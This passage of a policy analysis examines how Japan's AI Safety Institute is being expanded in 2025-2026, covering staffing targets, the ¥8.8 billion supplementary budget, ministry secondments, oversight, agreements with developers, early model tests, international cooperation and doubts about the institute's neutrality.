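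The goal of pre-release evaluation was new, since the party's December 2023 list had not mentioned testing models. But the word "commission" leaves the decision to the developers. A company that already lets British and American testers evaluate its models needs a reason to add a third government. It might value expertise in Japanese or goodwill in a large market, but the party did not explain why companies would use the institute.

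The party made five requests:

- increase the staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark for numbers and quality
- have every ministry second staff to the institute, and have those most involved in digital policy send several people
- let the institute hire experts on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants
- give the Cabinet Office joint oversight of the institute's work, with stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and METI
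- consider hosting an AI summit in Japan at an early date

As in 2023, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. The hearing list annexed to White Paper 2.0 shows that institute director Murakami and Cabinet Office officials spoke to the party about strengthening the institute on 26 November, three weeks before the recommendation. The people who wanted more staff and money had therefore already made their case. The first request also presupposed a supplementary budget with money for the institute. The party probably helped most with requests that officials could not settle among themselves, such as secondments from reluctant ministries and a change in who oversees the institute.

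### An order for 200 staff and a plan for 100

Takaichi gave the order at a meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters. She told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, to gather people from all ministries, industry and universities. She set a target of 200 staff, on a par with Britain, but gave no deadline.

The Cabinet Office turned the order into a roadmap in April 2026, in a set of slides titled *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*. The institute would grow to 60 people during fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and to 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap sets no date for reaching the 200 that Takaichi asked for. Even if the plan is met, in early 2029 the institute will have half that number, and a third of the 300 that Britain was aiming for in 2025.

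There are reasons to grow more slowly. An office of 30 people can't easily train 170 newcomers, and advisers told the Cabinet Office to set priorities that matched the institute's resources. But if officials considered 200 staff unrealistic, they should have said whether and when they meant to reach that number. For now, they are working toward the party's target of 60, with the prime minister's 200 as a distant aim.

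The first staff figures after the order showed no growth. In slides dated 21 May 2026, Murakami put the staff at about 30 as of March and said the institute planned to expand to about 60. The ministries were not due to send people until April at the earliest, so the March figure is too early to show whether the plan is working.

### How far ¥8.8 billion goes

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion for strengthening the institute, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. The total also covers research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology is to carry out under contract. The Cabinet Office did not break down the total in its January or April 2026 slides, so the institute's own share is unclear.

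The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the institute's funds to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI would then pass them to the IPA. According to METI's January plan, the IPA would hire private companies to do much of the work. The institute was to deliver a guide and a risk-testing tool for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It was also to deliver three datasets, a program for evaluating models and a design for certifying AI systems as safe.

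METI's plan continued the institute's reliance on contractors, which the Cabinet Office had noted in January. The ¥8.8 billion also pays for a study of how to evaluate frontier models in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility. The study is preparation for the party's first goal, and the evaluations would come later.

The larger problem is that supplementary money may not recur. In its request for the regular fiscal 2026 budget, the Cabinet Office appears to have sought only about ¥680 million for work with the institute and its partners on the secure use of AI agents. One-off money makes it hard to offer experts long-term jobs, though it is enough to buy tools. The government's draft budget for fiscal 2027, normally settled in late December, should show whether the institute has gained steadier funding.

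### Finding the people

In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for secondees. It planned for 13 but was still arranging the details in April. Five would write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, and work on data quality and certification. Three would handle management, three would handle security, one would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use and misuse AI. The secondees would arrive between April and about July and stay for one or two years.

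The party had asked every ministry to take part, but the Cabinet Office approached only those it considered necessary. The secondees would be mid-level officials, not researchers, so few of them could test a model. They could relieve the technical staff of paperwork. They would also take some knowledge of AI safety back to their ministries, which was one of the party's reasons for the request. Thirteen secondees would bring the staff to about 44, so the institute would need to hire about 16 others to reach 60.

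Pay matters most for those 16, because they could earn far more at an AI company. In January the Cabinet Office tasked METI and the IPA with changing the pay scales and internal rules so that the institute could offer high and flexible salaries. By April the institute was recruiting staff, mainly researchers. But in May the party's White Paper 2.0 again asked for high and flexible pay, which suggests that the party did not consider the matter settled.

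### Who should oversee the institute

The Cabinet Office leads the government's AI policy but has no formal authority over the IPA, which answers to METI and the Digital Agency, so it had to send the supplementary money through METI. If it shared oversight of the IPA, it could give the agency an annual operating grant itself and would have a direct say in how the institute used the money.

Officials accepted the idea but pointed out that it requires a change in the law. In January they promised to coordinate that change as a medium- to long-term task. In April they wrote that they needed to examine the legal change and stable funding by about the end of spring. Spring passed without a change, and on 1 July Japan AISI still named METI and the Digital Agency as responsible for its host.

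The government could use the bill to revise the AI Act to make the change. Under the November outline, the institute would have a larger role, but that would not necessarily bring joint oversight. The government could give the institute new tasks while leaving it with the same parent ministries and uncertain income.

### Agreements with developers, and the first tests

The institute's best route to unreleased models is agreements with the companies that make them. It signed the first, a memorandum with Anthropic, on 29 October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi that day and also spoke to the party's digital headquarters. The institute signed a second memorandum, with OpenAI, on 29 May 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

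The Cabinet Office hopes to build on these agreements. Its April slides list future work to test whether people could misuse partner companies' new products to cause serious harm. The institute would begin with language models and move on to agents and robots. It would have to build a test environment with the IPA and other partners before carrying out evaluations on subjects that include chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The officials also wanted to use Japan's security clearance system to protect information. Developers are likely to insist on similar protection, since a leak from a tester could expose an unreleased model's weaknesses.

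By October 2026 the institute had made a start by measuring how well several models could develop code for cyberattacks. It judged the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be "limited". 春夏冬 noted that, on a 16-point scale, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. This work was progress since January, and it served the party's second goal.

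But these models were already on the market, so testing them required no special trust from a developer, and the results came too late to influence the decision to release them. No developer is known to have given the institute a model to test before release.

### The summit and the work abroad

Takaichi also told ministries to work towards an AI summit in Japan as early as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). India was to host the next summit in February 2026 and Switzerland had announced one for 2027, so in January the Cabinet Office aimed for 2028 or later. It had also heard that other countries were interested. In May the party changed its request, asking the government to bid for fiscal 2028.

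Officials hoped that hosting a summit would bring Japan investment, skilled people and influence over international rules. Japan had not been prominent at earlier summits. It sent only parliamentary vice-ministers, who hold the most junior political post in a ministry, to attend the first three in person. Kishida joined the first online and sent a video message to the second. Hosting would force the government to take a more visible part, but a summit lasts only a few days and does not add to the institute's ability to test models.

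The regular technical work takes place in the international network of institutes, which Britain has coordinated since November 2025. By February 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new name omits the word "safety", as do those of the British and American institutes. The members completed their first guidance on best practice in evaluation around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

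On 8 and 9 October, the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint workshop, with 30 of their researchers and engineers. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for generative AI used in Japan. Its eight working groups cover subjects including bias, disinformation, information leaks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The South Koreans presented their work on red-teaming multimodal models. The Japanese institute could learn from this work because its own guide contains a detailed example only for a text-based system.

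South Korea is a useful partner because it also has to test models in a language other than English. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese or Korean, and American developers have less reason to look for such failures. However, the two institutes did not announce a joint project or further meetings.

### The institute in White Paper 2.0 and the second Basic Plan

In White Paper 2.0 of May 2026, the party presented the institute as part of the technical controls that, together with laws and public understanding, should make AI trustworthy. It repeated its requests for staff, secondments, pay and secure funding, but did not mention joint oversight by name.

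It also called for the institute to help the National Cybersecurity Office gather and analyse information if someone discovers a dangerous weakness, or if a large cyberattack or malfunction occurs. The office would warn the operators of essential services. The party wanted the government to use the institute's knowledge and contacts to protect banks and infrastructure from models like Anthropic's Mythos. For schools, it asked the education ministry to set up a working group with the institute to write guidelines for companies that supply AI. Each task is sensible, but an institute of about 30 people would struggle to do them all and prepare for pre-release evaluations too.

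The government revised its AI Basic Plan about six months after adopting the first version. The June draft promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). When the AI Strategy Headquarters settled the plan on 10 July, Takaichi said that the government would strengthen the institute and review the AI Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. She gave no staffing target in the remarks published by the prime minister's office. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, according to the law firm network One Asia Lawyers.

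Takaichi tied the institute's growth to a change in the law, which the party had not done in December 2025. This improved on the party's first goal, because the institute no longer has to rely entirely on developers' goodwill if they must answer to the Japanese government by law.

### Can the institute be neutral?

In its April slides, the Cabinet Office calls the institute a "public third-party body" that checks the safety and reliability of AI from an expert and neutral standpoint. The same slides say the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Murakami described its purpose the same way in May. The institute therefore has a reason to be lenient in its checks, because its purpose includes increasing the use of AI.

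Other documents make this worry more concrete. In METI's plan for the supplementary money, the intended result is higher private investment in AI. A Cabinet Office official began a March 2026 talk on the office's expectations of the institute by describing how little the Japanese use AI. In Japan, 27% of individuals had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. When Takaichi thanked Amodei for Anthropic's cooperation with the institute, she added that she hoped the company would invest more in Japan. If the institute judged an Anthropic model harshly, it could be awkward for a government that wants the company to invest.

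The government's implicit reply is that safety supports promotion, because people will use AI more if they can trust it. On this view, an institute that approved unsafe products would soon lose its credibility and discourage the adoption it was meant to support. One of the institute's three missions is to help prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security. A purely protective mission would not guarantee independence either. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American institute's staff have been reporting to the White House, and this has raised concerns about their independence.

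The reply is convincing for faults that users notice, such as biased answers or leaked data, because these put customers off. It is weaker for the rare and severe dangers that pre-release evaluation is mainly supposed to find. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be popular and profitable for years before anyone used it that way, and until then a warning from the institute would only slow adoption.

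The party's first goal makes the problem worse, because a developer that commissions its own evaluation can choose another evaluator if it expects a bad result. A legal duty to undergo testing would remove that option, and requiring the institute to publish its methods and findings would make lenient evaluations easier to spot. Joint oversight by the Cabinet Office would help with the institute's funding but not its neutrality, because the Cabinet Office also leads the campaign to increase AI use in Japan.
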